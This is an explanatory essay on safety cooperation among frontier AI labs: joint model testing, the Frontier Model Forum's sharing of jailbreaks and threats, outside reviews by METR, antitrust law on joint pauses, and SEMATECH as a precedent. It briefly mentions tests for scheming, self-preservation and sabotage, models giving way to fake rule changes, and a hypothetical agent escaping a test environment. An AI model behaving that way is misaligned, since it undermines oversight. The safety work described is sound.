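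Both companies warned against reading too much into the numbers. OpenAI knew its own models much better than it knew Claude, and it had developed most of the scheming tasks against its own smaller models, so the tasks may have missed weaknesses peculiar to Claude. Both sets of tests were deliberately difficult and don't indicate how often a model misbehaves in ordinary use. Anthropic still made a good case for joint testing. There are so many ways to design test scenarios, it wrote in a report quoted by VentureBeat, that "no single research team can explore the full space."

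A company that tests only its own models gets used to their particular faults, which can differ from those of another lab's models. In one of OpenAI's tests, the models had to tutor maths without giving away the answer. Sonnet 4 resisted appeals to authority, such as a message from a "program director", but accepted claims that the rules had changed during the lesson. o3 had the opposite weakness. OpenAI found it useful that Anthropic had tested subjects OpenAI had not concentrated on, such as whistleblowing, and Anthropic said that testing OpenAI's models had improved its own tools.

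The exercise did less to make the tested models safer. They were already in public use when the two companies tested them in 2025, although Fortune (2026) later described the companies as testing each other's models before release. OpenAI responded to several of the criticisms by pointing to improvements in GPT-5, which it had launched earlier in August and which Anthropic had not tested in the exercise. This made the bad results easier to publish, since they mostly concerned products that OpenAI was already replacing.

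### Anthropic's withdrawal of OpenAI's access

Between the testing and the publication, the companies quarrelled over the access that the tests depended on. At the end of July 2025, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's commercial access to Claude. Anthropic spokesman Christopher Nulty said that OpenAI's technical staff had been using Claude Code, the company's programming tool, ahead of the launch of GPT-5, which he called "a direct violation of our terms of service". The terms forbid customers to use Claude to build a competing product, according to Wired, which broke the story and is quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Revokes OpenAI's Access To Claude Over Terms of Service Violation*.

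According to Crouse (2025) in *Claude API Controversy*, OpenAI replied that evaluating other companies' systems was normal in the industry, both to measure progress and to improve safety. OpenAI said it was disappointed because Anthropic could still use OpenAI's API. The Decoder's *Anthropic blocks OpenAI from accessing Claude models over alleged contract breach* reports that OpenAI had connected Claude to its internal tools and systematically compared Claude with its own models. Anthropic said that OpenAI would keep access for benchmarking and safety evaluations.

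Both accounts could be true. Safety research, such as checking whether Claude refuses a dangerous request, uses the same API as market research, such as checking how well it writes code, and the same people often do both. Safety results also have a commercial use, because they help a competitor decide how cautious to make its next model. Anthropic's exception for safety evaluations therefore depends on what OpenAI does with the answers, which Anthropic can't see.

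Anthropic has continued to test competitors' models on its own. In a study from the summer of 2026, Anthropic (2026) put models from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and two Chinese labs through simulations designed to provoke serious misbehaviour. It could include its own restricted Mythos Preview, but the rival models it used, such as GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.3, were already on the market. Such testing needs no cooperation, so it can continue when relations are bad, but the tester has to work around the other company's safeguards and gets no access to models before release.

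Relations were bad in early 2026. Fortune reported that Sam Altman had called an Anthropic advertising campaign "clearly dishonest", and that he and Dario Amodei had refused to hold hands for a group photograph with India's prime minister. It is unclear how much this matters. The researchers who ran the 2025 tests evidently got on well enough to finish and publish the work after the dispute over access. But their chief executives decide whether to repeat the tests with unreleased models, which would require much more trust.

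### Why labs keep safety work to themselves

Customers read safety results too. A business that wants answers will not like a refusal rate of 70 percent, and a bank's lawyers will not like a model that helps with crimes if the user asks a few times. A company that finds such a fault in its own model can fix it before telling anyone, but if a competitor finds it first, the company loses control over when the fault is disclosed and perhaps how it is described. OpenAI and Anthropic treated each other kindly in 2025, but other labs are not obliged to do the same.

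Safety research can also be dual use in a mild, commercial sense, because some safety techniques make a model more appealing to customers. OpenAI, for example, uses a training technique called Safe Completions partly so that its models refuse dangerous requests but still answer harmless ones. A lab that explained every detail of such a technique would help its rivals sell their models, so labs have a reason to publish the results of safety research but withhold details of the method.

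The most sensitive information concerns unreleased models. A lab that warns others about an alarming ability in such a model also tells competitors that the ability is within reach, and perhaps which line of research leads to it. Anthropic (2025), for example, removed some passages from the public version of its pilot risk report on Claude Opus 4 because they might help people misuse AI, and others because they were commercially sensitive "to a degree not justified by any commensurate public benefit". Anthropic made that judgement itself, though its technical employees and an outside reviewer could read the full text.

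Some of the reluctance is ordinary corporate caution. In an online discussion, *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem*, one participant suggested that a lab's lawyers and press officers might let researchers share work on extreme risks with other labs even if they blocked its publication, because private sharing would be less likely to embarrass the company. This is speculation, but plausible. If it is right, private channels could carry some research that never appears in a journal.

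The labs publish a lot, sometimes together. In 2025 researchers from several labs, including OpenAI and Anthropic, wrote a joint paper on monitoring a model's reasoning and called the method fragile but effective. Anthropic has released Bloom, a tool that generates behavioural tests automatically, along with results for 16 frontier models from various developers. Anthropic took only a few days to devise and run the four tests it published, including ones for self-preservation and long-running sabotage. These publications all cover how to look for bad behaviour, and they use models that anyone can buy. Counting papers would reveal little about what the labs leave out, since a decision not to publish usually leaves no public record.

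### The Frontier Model Forum

Labs can share some other information privately through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-supported non-profit that Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft founded in July 2023. Its director, Meserole (2026), told a congressional subcommittee in June 2026 that it had six members, the four founders plus Amazon and Meta. All six are American. Neither xAI nor any European lab, such as Mistral AI, is a member.

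In March 2025 all the members signed an agreement to share information about frontier AI. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* lists what it covers:

- vulnerabilities, meaning flaws that undermine a model's safety or security, such as a jailbreak or poisoned training data
- threats, meaning attempts to break into or manipulate a model, including who is behind them and how they work
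- capabilities of concern, meaning abilities that could cause harm on a large scale, for example with biological weapons or cyberattacks, or through a model acting on its own

The agreement is voluntary and deliberately narrow. The members' experts and lawyers took about a year to settle its scope and legal protections. Before that, the members had practised sharing material that was about to be published anyway. When Anthropic published several jailbreaks and OpenAI published reports on people who misused its models, the Forum helped them notify researchers at the other companies.

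The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026 reports that members had shared information in all three categories, including collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. They had also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data for dual-use prompts, which are questions about biology or computer security that either a student or an attacker might ask. The Forum gives no figures and no example of an attack that a warning prevented. Its claim that the exchange has made models safer is believable, but outsiders cannot check it.

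Jailbreaks were a sensible place for labs to start. A trick that works on one model often works on others, so a warning is useful to the recipient, and the sender loses little because it is usually about to fix the flaw. Banks share information about fraud for much the same reason. Warnings about dangerous capabilities, the third category, are a harder test of the agreement because they also reveal a competitor's progress. The Forum has not disclosed how often members send these warnings or how long after the discovery they send them.

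Members have also used the Forum to protect their business. The blog post *Frontier Model Forum*, citing Bloomberg, reports that in April 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google began sharing methods for detecting adversarial distillation by Chinese companies. Distillation means training a model on the answers of a better one, in this case without permission. All three American labs lose if someone copies their models cheaply, and none gains an advantage over the others by helping to stop it. Outside competition gave them a common interest that they lack when comparing the safety of their models.

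The agreement among the Frontier Model Forum's members is not public, so outsiders can't tell whether a company faces consequences for receiving warnings but sending none. The Forum's information sharing is also not a system for reporting accidents. In slides hosted by NIST, the Forum distinguishes information sharing from incident reporting, in which a company tells an authority what happened within a set time, and from incident response, in which those affected contain the damage. If an agent escapes from a lab's test environment, the Forum's published categories of shared information may cover the flaw that let it out, but they do not clearly require the lab to report the escape. The categories do not include safety research itself, such as better ways to train a model to be honest.

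The Forum also plans to test exchanges with non-member companies, starting with other frontier labs, and to build secure channels to governments. In a May 2026 brief, the Frontier Model Forum (2026) describes how a lab might already tell an agency informally about a new capability or early results from its own tests, and calls for "clearer frameworks and protections" to encourage this. The protections are meant at least partly to address legal risk, including risk under antitrust law.

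Others are also building exchanges. In August 2026 the Open Secure AI Alliance, a group linked to Nvidia, announced plans for a Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE) to share information about threats involving AI agents (Muncaster, 2026, *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*). More exchanges could bring in more companies, but a lab's warning could also fail to reach a company at risk that has not joined the same exchange, unless the organisers agree to pass warnings on. The Forum has said it wants such systems to work together.

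### Outside assessors with inside access

A lab that will not show its unreleased models to a competitor may show them to a third party. METR, a Californian non-profit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, read the full version of Anthropic's 2025 risk report as its outside reviewer. It then reviewed part of a February 2026 Anthropic report on the risk that AI will automate AI research itself. METR saw five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version, saw the draft of an internal review, and got answers to more than two dozen questions, according to its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026). METR (2026) published both its original review and a revised one, written in anticipation of changes to Anthropic's report, and explained the differences. Readers can therefore see how the assessment changed, which is rarely possible when a company and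 its reviewer settle everything before publication.

METR also tried this with several rivals at once. From February to March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let it study the risk from AI agents they used internally. Each gave it access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought, the unedited reasoning that labs often hide from customers because competitors could train on it. The four companies would probably not have shown this to one another. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that, except where noted, the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions. This statement is a useful safeguard because it lets a company keep secrets but makes it harder to use secrecy to make a bad assessment look like a good one.

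In its review of Anthropic's February report, METR also tried to mark where its conclusions relied on evidence the public cannot see, so readers know which conclusions they still have to trust METR on.

The labs decide whether such reviews continue. Anthropic asked METR for the 2025 review and called it a pilot for a possible future system of accountability. The 2026 study of four companies was also a pilot, and a lab that disliked its findings could decline to join the next one. AISI's access also depends on the developers' permission.

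Outside reviewers address a different problem from the Frontier Model Forum's. They can verify that a lab's account of its own safety is honest, which competitors and the public otherwise have to take on trust. But they can't tell OpenAI how Anthropic fixed a fault, or vice versa, unless the company that fixed it agrees or the finding can go into a public report. METR can still apply the skill it gains at one lab to the next. If it uses the same tests at both companies, it could make the like-for-like comparison that they said they could not make in 2025, and neither would have to show its models to the other. METR would then be close to a joint testing body, although it has no common rules to enforce.

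### A standards authority run by the labs

On 15 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The body would be modelled on FINRA, the self-regulatory organisation that oversees American stockbrokers. The labs had first wanted federal oversight, according to Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026). The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reported that they now planned to go ahead without it and hoped to start by the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

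A Chinese news report, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李, 2026), relays more of The Information's account. The White House had considered a public–private regulator and drafted an order, but the idea stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia publicly opposed it. Officials then told the three labs to agree on standards among themselves first. The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI would support outside testing before release, set rules for reporting accidents, specify how labs should carry out their existing voluntary commitments, and accredit auditors. Accident reporting and auditing are among the things the Forum's exchange lacks.

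The planners had not decided whether the authority should test models itself. Some wanted it to run tests in addition to CAISI's, because they doubted CAISI had the resources to keep up. They also disagreed about whom the rules should cover. Meta and many developers of open models would probably not be in the first round of assessments, though the authority could include them once their models became capable enough.

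A person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum was sceptical of the idea, saying that companies and politicians sometimes respond to worries about risk by founding another organisation. The Forum's record partly supports this view, since after three years it still had no public rules or independent auditors. But FINRA can fine its members and expel them from the industry, and an authority with even a small part of that power would be a real change. Competitors would also have reason to fear it. Some people in the industry worry that the authority will become a barrier to entry, especially for open-model developers, who might have to meet standards they did not help write.

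## The 2026 dispute over antitrust law and AI safety cooperation

Antitrust law, which Europeans call competition law, forbids agreements between competitors that restrict competition. A lab therefore needs legal advice before working with a rival on safety. In 2024 Anthropic asked the US government to explain which kinds of safety coordination were allowed. In September 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked for a waiver, and labs, regulators, senators and customers soon argued publicly about it. Much of the dispute conflated sharing safety research with agreeing to slow down development, though the law treats the two very differently.

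### What American law forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 outlaws "every contract, combination … or conspiracy, in restraint of trade". Almost any business contract restrains trade a little, so the courts read this as a ban on unreasonable restraints only. They have two main ways of deciding whether a restraint is unreasonable.

Some agreements are illegal per se, meaning a court condemns them without hearing the reasons for them. Agreements to fix prices, divide up customers or limit output are usually in this category because they so rarely do any good. Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. They occasionally apply this rule to limits on output too, when rivals have to cooperate for the product to exist. In 1984 the Supreme Court applied it to a college sports association's restrictions on televised football,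 because teams can't play each other without common rules, but still struck the restrictions down.

The Justice Department, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the states can all enforce antitrust law. But Felstead (2025) points out in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that businesses and individuals bring most of the lawsuits. If they win, they can recover three times their losses. As a hypothetical example, suppose several labs with a combined ten million subscribers, each paying $20 a month, agree to hold back new models for six months. If a court finds that this made the subscriptions worth 5 percent less, the loss is $60 million and the damages are $180 million. Potential damages of this size give a company's lawyers reason to worry about customers as well as regulators.

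### The Professional Engineers ruling

A lab would want to reply that it had agreed to slow down for the sake of safety. The Supreme Court rejected a very similar defence in 1978. The National Society of Professional Engineers had an ethical rule against competitive bidding, and argued that engineers who competed on price would do worse work and endanger the public. The Court called this argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". It did not need to decide whether bidding was dangerous because, in its view, Congress had already chosen competition when it passed the Act in 1890.

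*Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026), by the same legal scholar, applies the ruling to AI. Labs defending an agreement to slow down would be arguing that competition is too dangerous for their industry, and Felstead thinks courts are unlikely to accept that. He allows that a judge might be more lenient because most victims of an AI catastrophe would never have bought anything from a lab. This distinction is weaker than it looks, because a badly built bridge also kills people who never hired the engineer. The scale of the possible harm is probably a better argument for leniency.

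The ruling bars competitors from using safety to justify restricting competition, but it still allows them to work together on safety. For example, a lab that tells a rival how to fix a fault is not restricting competition.

### Protection for joint research

In 1984 Congress passed the National Cooperative Research Act, after its supporters argued that the fear of lawsuits was holding back American technology. A second Act extended it to joint production in 1993. SEMATECH, the chip makers' research consortium, was an early user. Under the two Acts, a court must judge a joint research venture by the rule of reason. If the venture has notified the Justice Department and the FTC, it pays only actual damages when it loses and can sometimes recover its legal costs when it wins.

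The Acts cover experiments, tests of models and prototypes, and exchanges of research information. They do not cover agreements to restrict a product's sale or divide a market, or exchanges of prices and sales figures that the research does not require. Felstead concludes that under these Acts labs could design safety tests together or trade technical benchmarks, but could not agree to pause. The labs in the example above would therefore still owe $180 million.

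Companies can also ask the Justice Department to review a proposed project in advance. The department responds with a business review letter saying that it does not intend to sue, that it does intend to, or that it declines to state its intentions. A letter saying it does not intend to sue is reassuring, but the department can change its position later, and the letter does not bind private plaintiffs. No lab seemed to have requested a letter when Felstead wrote in 2025. He suggests labs may have feared that the department would decline to state its intentions, which would have left them more exposed than before.

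The two agencies published more general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in 2000 and withdrew them in December 2024. The guidelines included "safety zones" for agreements that the agencies would presume lawful. One zone covered research ventures that had at least three independent rivals doing comparable work. A joint project of the leading AI labs would probably not have qualified, but its lawyers would have known how the agencies reasoned. According to Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, Andrew Ferguson, who now chairs the FTC, voted against withdrawing the guidelines. In the first half of 2026 the agencies opened a public inquiry into new guidance, and several respondents asked them to protect safety work by AI labs.

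European law reaches similar results through exemptions. Article 101 of the EU's main treaty bans agreements that restrict competition, but exempts those that bring technical progress, share the benefit with consumers and restrict competition no more than necessary, as long as real competition remains. A 2023 regulation automatically exempts much joint research, but partners who compete with each other qualify only if their combined market share is no more than 25 percent, so the leading labs might need an individual assessment. The automatic exemption generally does not cover agreements that limit output.

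### Three agreements between labs

Suppose a lab discovers that a certain kind of prompt gets its model to explain how to make a nerve agent, and warns its competitors. A court would almost certainly apply the rule of reason, and the labs would probably win, because nobody has promised to sell less or charge more and everyone's product gets safer. Congress set a good precedent in computer security in 2015, when it exempted the exchange of information about cyber threats from antitrust law. But if the warning also reveals when the next model will go on sale or what it will cost, a plaintiff could argue that the labs were using safety reports to coordinate their business. Labs can avoid this by leaving such details out, and the members of the Frontier Model Forum already exchange warnings of this kind.

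If the labs adopt a common test of whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon, customers can compare models more easily, which can help competition. A 2004 amendment also gave standards bodies the same protection as research ventures. But a standard can keep competitors out. In 1988 the Supreme Court ruled against a maker of steel electrical conduit that had helped to pack a fire-safety association's meeting to keep plastic conduit out of its code. The leading labs might likewise choose a test that costs millions of dollars to run, or one that suits their own way of building models. Labs can reduce the risk by letting smaller companies help write the test, and by leaving each company free to decide what to do about its own result.

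If the labs instead promise each other to withhold any model that fails, they are close to an agreement to delay releases. Such an agreement is the riskiest of the three because it deliberately reduces the labs' own output. It may well be illegal per se, in which case the court would not consider whether the delay had prevented a disaster.

| Agreement | Likely treatment | Main legal danger | Existing protection |
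|---|---|---|---|
| Report a dangerous flaw | Rule of reason | Report reveals prices or launch plans | 1984 and 1993 Acts, if under a contract; 2015 law for cyber threats |
| Adopt a common test | Rule of reason | Test shuts out smaller rivals | 1984 and 1993 Acts, as amended in 2004 |
| Delay a release together | Probably illegal per se | Labs sell less, by design | None without government action |

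The antitrust risk of a coordinated pause depends on how the labs arrange it. Felstead discusses a scheme by the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, in which a lab stops work on a model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities, and other labs are told and stop similar work until someone has dealt with the danger. There is little legal risk if each lab makes its own decision under public pressure, because there is no agreement, but the risk is high if the labs sign a contract to stop together. Each lab could instead hire the same independent auditor and promise the auditor that it will stop when told to. That is easier to defend, but one company's failed test would still halt another company's product. If a statute required the pause, the labs would not break antitrust law by obeying it.

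A lab will stop only if it is confident that its rivals have stopped too, so it wants firm commitments, inspections and some penalty for cheating. Felstead notes that a plaintiff would use these same things to prove that an illegal agreement existed. Labs that share research, by contrast, are safer if they write the agreement down, because the 1984 and 1993 Acts protect people who are making or carrying out a contract.

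### The exemption in the defence bill

By June 2026 the idea of a pause had spread beyond academic papers. The Anthropic Institute, Anthropic's research arm on the effects of AI, published an essay on AI systems that could design their own successors. It said the company expected to slow down or pause temporarily if other leading developers verifiably did the same.

Congress was already considering narrower protection. Senators Jim Banks (Republican, Indiana) and Adam Schiff (Democrat, California) wanted to add it to the annual defence bill, to which members attach many other measures because it nearly always passes. Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had secured a narrow exemption for AI companies in the bill earlier in the year. The Congressional Record lists an amendment that Schiff and Banks submitted together to the Senate's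 version, probably for the same purpose.

Representative Latta also proposed an exemption for work on AI security risks, in an amendment that the House Rules Committee (2026) posted in June. The amendment requires notice to the Attorney General and the FTC of a "delay or limitation", including the specific risk and the scope of the restriction. A company that receives information under the exemption must use it for security and have internal controls against other uses. The exemption is an affirmative defence, so a company that is sued must prove that it qualifies. These precautions are sensible, but the mention of delays shows how easily an exemption for sharing warnings can grow to cover holding back products.

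According to Cooper and Burke's *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (2026), the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the defence bill by mid-October. The final text, the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), had not yet been introduced in the House by early December. Whatever it contains, the labs had no exemption in force that autumn.

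### Amodei's essay and the talks between labs

In "We Must Pace the Frontier", published on 12 September, Amodei warned that within as little as six months AI agents might be able to shut down the internet. He called on the industry to slow development together and put more effort into safety, but recognised the legal problem. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, quotes him as saying that the government should mediate talks between labs "or at least enable" them. The government would not have to take part, but it would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations".

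Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly responded favourably the same day. But Altman disagreed about the law, writing that OpenAI did not think it had to wait for an exemption or legislation before starting work. Three days later Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, said the company had been talking to Anthropic and Google about safety for several weeks. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Says It’s Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026) reports that he saw no need for a waiver.

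Two of the three labs in the talks disagreed in public about whether the talks were legally safe. They may have had different things in mind. Amodei wanted to discuss the pace of development, which is the legally riskiest subject for competitors to discuss. The talks have produced plans for the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, which would work on testing, accident reports and auditing. That work is much closer to a common test than to a joint delay, so Lehane was probably right about that part. The three labs have announced no common limit on how fast they will develop new models.

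### The lawsuit

On 18 September, six days after the essay, four paying subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI's owner, SpaceX, in a federal court in California. They want to represent paying subscribers nationwide. They argue that the companies illegally agreed to slow down, mostly through the public statements of 12 September, and that this will give subscribers less for their money. Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'* reports that the plaintiffs are from Florida and California.

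The plaintiffs do not object to the companies asking Congress for regulation or an exemption. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, said AI "could kill us all" if private agreements between the most powerful companies controlled its safety. That warning is in tension with seeking damages on the grounds that new models may arrive too slowly, though someone can consistently believe that AI is dangerous and that its makers should not decide how fast it develops.

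The plaintiffs' first difficulty is proving that there was an agreement. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court held that similar behavior by competitors is not enough, even if each is watching the others. Four executives saying on the same day that slower progress would be a good idea does not clearly show that they promised each other anything. But an agreement need not be written, and the talks that Lehane described had begun before the essay appeared. What the companies said to each other in those weeks could matter more than their social media posts.

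The subscribers also have to show that they lost something. Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 in November, which suggests that it has not agreed to stop. No ruling has been reported so far. The case may well fail, but even a weak case costs money to defend, and the plaintiffs can demand internal documents if the judge lets it go forward. The speed of the lawsuit supports Felstead's argument that the fear of litigation can deter labs whether or not they would win.

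### Exemption, guidance or neither

Felstead thinks legislation would be the cleanest solution. He supports a Law Reform Institute draft, modelled on the 2015 cybersecurity law, that would exempt sharing information and assistance about "frontier model risk". The Justice Department and the FTC could still ask a court to stop anticompetitive conduct. To allow pauses, he would amend the 1993 Act to permit limits on output in response to a specific danger, under a transparent, temporary and reviewable process. He opposes a general exemption for the labs.

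The US Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, asked antitrust experts from across the political spectrum whether labs that agree to slow down need special protection. *AI & Antitrust* (2026), which the Chamber published on 17 November, reports that most of them would rather leave the statutes alone. The most common answer was that no exemption was needed but that guidance would be useful. Several respondents suggested business review letters, and one asked for "prompt (!)" replies. One reason given for preferring guidance was that it is easier to correct than a statute when the technology changes. Some respondents also did not trust Congress to write a good exemption. The Chamber chose the panelists, so they are not a representative sample of the profession.

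One expert respondent thought that *Professional Engineers* arguably prevents agencies and courts from weighing safety benefits against harm to competition. If so, the agencies cannot make a joint slowdown lawful by issuing guidance that approves it. They can promise not to sue, but subscribers can still sue, as they did in September. The problem hardly arises for sharing research, which does little harm to competition.

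Others think existing antitrust law already lets the labs cooperate enough on safety. Evan Miller, a lawyer at Vinson & Elkins, argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that the law permits more joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests, through options that offer different degrees of protection and oversight.

Critics of the companies see the request as a cover for collusion. FTC chairman Ferguson said on 15 September that when companies ask for "a host of regulations and an antitrust exemption" at the same time, "all of my alarm bells go off". In his view, the regulations would keep new competitors out and the exemption would let existing companies stop competing. He was giving a personal opinion and did not name Anthropic (Godoy 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, had told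 a hearing that there was "no world" in which he would agree to an exemption for such powerful companies. The administration later called the labs' request "moat-digging", a business term for building protection against competitors, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

The suspicion extends beyond the right. Hanley and Rao's *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026), published in the liberal magazine *Washington Monthly*, calls the request a ruse but also proposes a structure for safety talks.

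Ferguson is right that the two requests are more dangerous together than apart. Three companies that helped write the safety rules and were also allowed to agree on the speed of development could shield themselves from competition. But his criticism applies to a broad exemption. Law360 reports that the companies asked Congress and regulators for one that would allow a coordinated slowdown, whereas Amodei's essay asked only for a narrow waiver for conversations. An exemption that covered reports of dangerous flaws, but not release dates, would not protect any company from competition.

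Neither kind looks likely to come from this administration. President Trump rejected the calls for regulation and described efforts to limit AI as part of a "conspiracy". When Trump received the companies' executives at the White House on 29 September, House Speaker Mike Johnson promised "steady hands" but no legislation, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026). The voluntary accord the companies signed that day needed no exemption because it requires no agreement between them.

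### How far the law prevents shared research

The labs' behaviour suggests that antitrust law is a modest obstacle to sharing research. Without a waiver, some of them have tested each other's models, exchanged warnings through the Frontier Model Forum and planned a common standards body. The September lawsuit challenged a supposed slowdown but none of these projects. If the law were the main obstacle, the labs would probably also have registered safety projects under the 1984 and 1993 Acts, or at least asked the Justice Department for a letter.

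Felstead offers some evidence on the other side, suggesting that OpenAI and Anthropic may have limited their 2025 tests to public models because they feared that testing unreleased ones would attract regulators. This is possible, since an unreleased model can show a competitor what is coming and roughly when, and antitrust lawyers tell companies not to exchange that sort of information. But the labs would have commercial reasons to hide unreleased models even without the Sherman Act. Legal caution may also help explain why the Forum's members needed a year to negotiate their agreement, though they did sign it.

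Even a small legal risk can deter labs from cooperating when the gain from cooperating is small. In the sharing game at the beginning, each lab gained 0.4 if both shared their findings. An expected legal cost of more than 0.4 for each lab would outweigh that gain, even if the labs trusted each other completely. Guidance could probably reduce this cost for warnings and common tests, where the law is already fairly favourable and the lawyers mostly want confirmation, but it would not change the commercial incentive to withhold findings.

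Antitrust law is a real barrier to a joint slowdown, and the labs seem unlikely to get around it by careful drafting, so they would need the government's help. Congress could require a pause or exempt one from antitrust law. A president who wanted a slowdown could also act without new legislation. Section 708 of the Defense Production Act lets the President arrange voluntary agreements between companies for national defence, and gives those who carry them out a defence against antitrust claims. Felstead mentions this option as a subject for further study.

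American permission would not be enough. Anthropic wrote in its June essay that a meaningful pause would need well-resourced labs in several countries to stop under the same conditions. A US waiver has no force under the EU's Article 101, which applies to agreements between American companies if they restrict competition in Europe. The European Commission, and the British competition authority under its own law, would have to decide separately on the pause.

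## SEMATECH: competing chip makers in one research consortium

In 1987 a group of competing American chip makers founded SEMATECH (Semiconductor Manufacturing Technology), a consortium whose members paid for research together and shared the results. They relied on the antitrust protection that Congress had given joint research in 1984. By 1988 SEMATECH had 14 members, including Intel, IBM, AT&T, Motorola and Texas Instruments. They planned to develop new chip manufacturing methods together, but that went badly, and from 1989 they spent a growing share of the money on improving the machines and materials they all bought.

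### Why the chip makers joined

In the mid-1970s American companies had about two-thirds of the world chip market and almost all of the market for chip-making equipment, according to William Spencer, a former head of SEMATECH, in the National Academies' *A Lesson About Precompetitive Collaboration*. By 1985 they had lost the lead to Japan. Japanese companies had done joint research from 1976, partly with government money, in the Very Large Scale Integration (VLSI) Project. *The Evolving Role of Semiconductor Consortia in the United States and Japan* (Ham, Linden and Appleyard, 1998) notes that the project later got some of the credit for helping Japan catch up.

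The Americans were still good at designing chips but had fallen behind in making them. Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, gave figures at a symposium recorded in the National Academies' *The U.S. Experience*. In American plants, 80 to 90 percent of wafers, the silicon discs on which chips are made, reached the end of the production line, compared with 98 percent in Japanese plants. With the same equipment, Japanese plants produced two to three times as many wafers in the same time. Intel and most of the American industry lost a significant amount of money in 1986.

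American chip makers had preferred to deal with the government only as a customer. Charles Sporck, the head of National Semiconductor, persuaded them to form a research consortium with government funding. He spent so much time on the campaign that he nearly let his own company fail, according to MIT Technology Review (2011). The industry told Washington that both the economy and national defence were at stake, and a Defense Department advisory board gave a similar warning in 1987 about relying on foreign chips. That December Congress authorised up to $100 million a year, which the consortium's members had to match.

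The money also changed the companies' reasons for joining. Clark McFadden, who chaired the session at which Moore spoke, thought SEMATECH would probably not have formed without the government, even if antitrust law had allowed it. He said government participation made the effort seem urgent and left most companies unwilling to be left out. Fear of Japan alone would not have had this effect, because a company can fear a foreign competitor and still hope others will pay for the research.

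### Money, governance and staff

Each member paid 1 percent of its semiconductor sales, with a minimum of $1 million and a maximum of $15 million a year. These limits favoured large companies. A firm with sales of $20 million would have paid 5 percent, and one with sales of $5 billion only 0.3 percent. According to *Federal Research* (1992), a report by GAO, Congress's audit agency, the members accounted for about 80 percent of American chip-making capacity. Most of the ten non-member companies that GAO interviewed had stayed out mainly because they were too small to afford the dues.

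The companies ran the consortium. Their senior executives sat on its governing board and on a technical board that set priorities and checked progress. An association of 138 equipment and materials suppliers had one vote on the governing board. DARPA, the Defense Department's research agency, attended the meetings but was not a member, and Congress had limited the department's power to change the research programme. DARPA still had some influence through the grant. Before it released money in 1988, it made SEMATECH promise to provide a detailed operating plan and devote at least 20 percent of its spending to outside research.

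SEMATECH built a factory in Austin, Texas, to try out new methods. *High-tech R&D subsidies* (Irwin and Klenow, 1996) reports that about 220 of its 400 technical staff were assignees, engineers whom member companies lent for 6 to 30 months. The assignees took what they learned back to their companies, and several executives told GAO that knowledge spread most easily this way. Spencer warned that companies had to send their best people and reward them when they returned, or competitors would hire them.

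The by-laws barred SEMATECH from selling chips. Members could do whatever research they liked on their own and could leave with two years' notice. Only American-owned companies could join, and in 1988 SEMATECH turned away a Japanese firm with operations in the United States. Irwin and Klenow identify the firm as Hitachi, while Flamm and Wang, in *SEMATECH Revisited*, identify it as NEC.

### From manufacturing processes to equipment

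The founders disagreed even about what kind of factory to build. Tech Monitor, a trade news site, reported that Intel wanted to mass-produce a simple product such as a memory chip, the industry's usual way to prove a new process. IBM wanted to make chips only in small numbers, and got its way. Moore said later that SEMATECH could do little to improve manufacturing without a factory running at full volume, as Intel had argued at the start.

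Two members did contribute valuable technology. Tech Monitor reported that IBM donated the design and process for a memory chip it planned to use in its own products later that year, and that AT&T donated those for another type of memory. Both companies used chips in their own computers or telephone equipment, so sharing knowledge with other chip makers probably threatened them less than it would have threatened a company that depended on chip sales.

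Most members were more guarded. One engineer told Spencer that her company had instructed her to "listen, don't talk, and lock your file cabinet". Ham and colleagues say SEMATECH changed direction in its second year mainly because members were reluctant to share process technology. Making a chip takes more than a hundred steps, and companies often master them by trial and error, without a full scientific explanation, so a good process is hard for a competitor to work out alone. The process also largely determines how many working chips a company gets from each wafer. A member that explained its process to 13 rivals would have given away much of its advantage.

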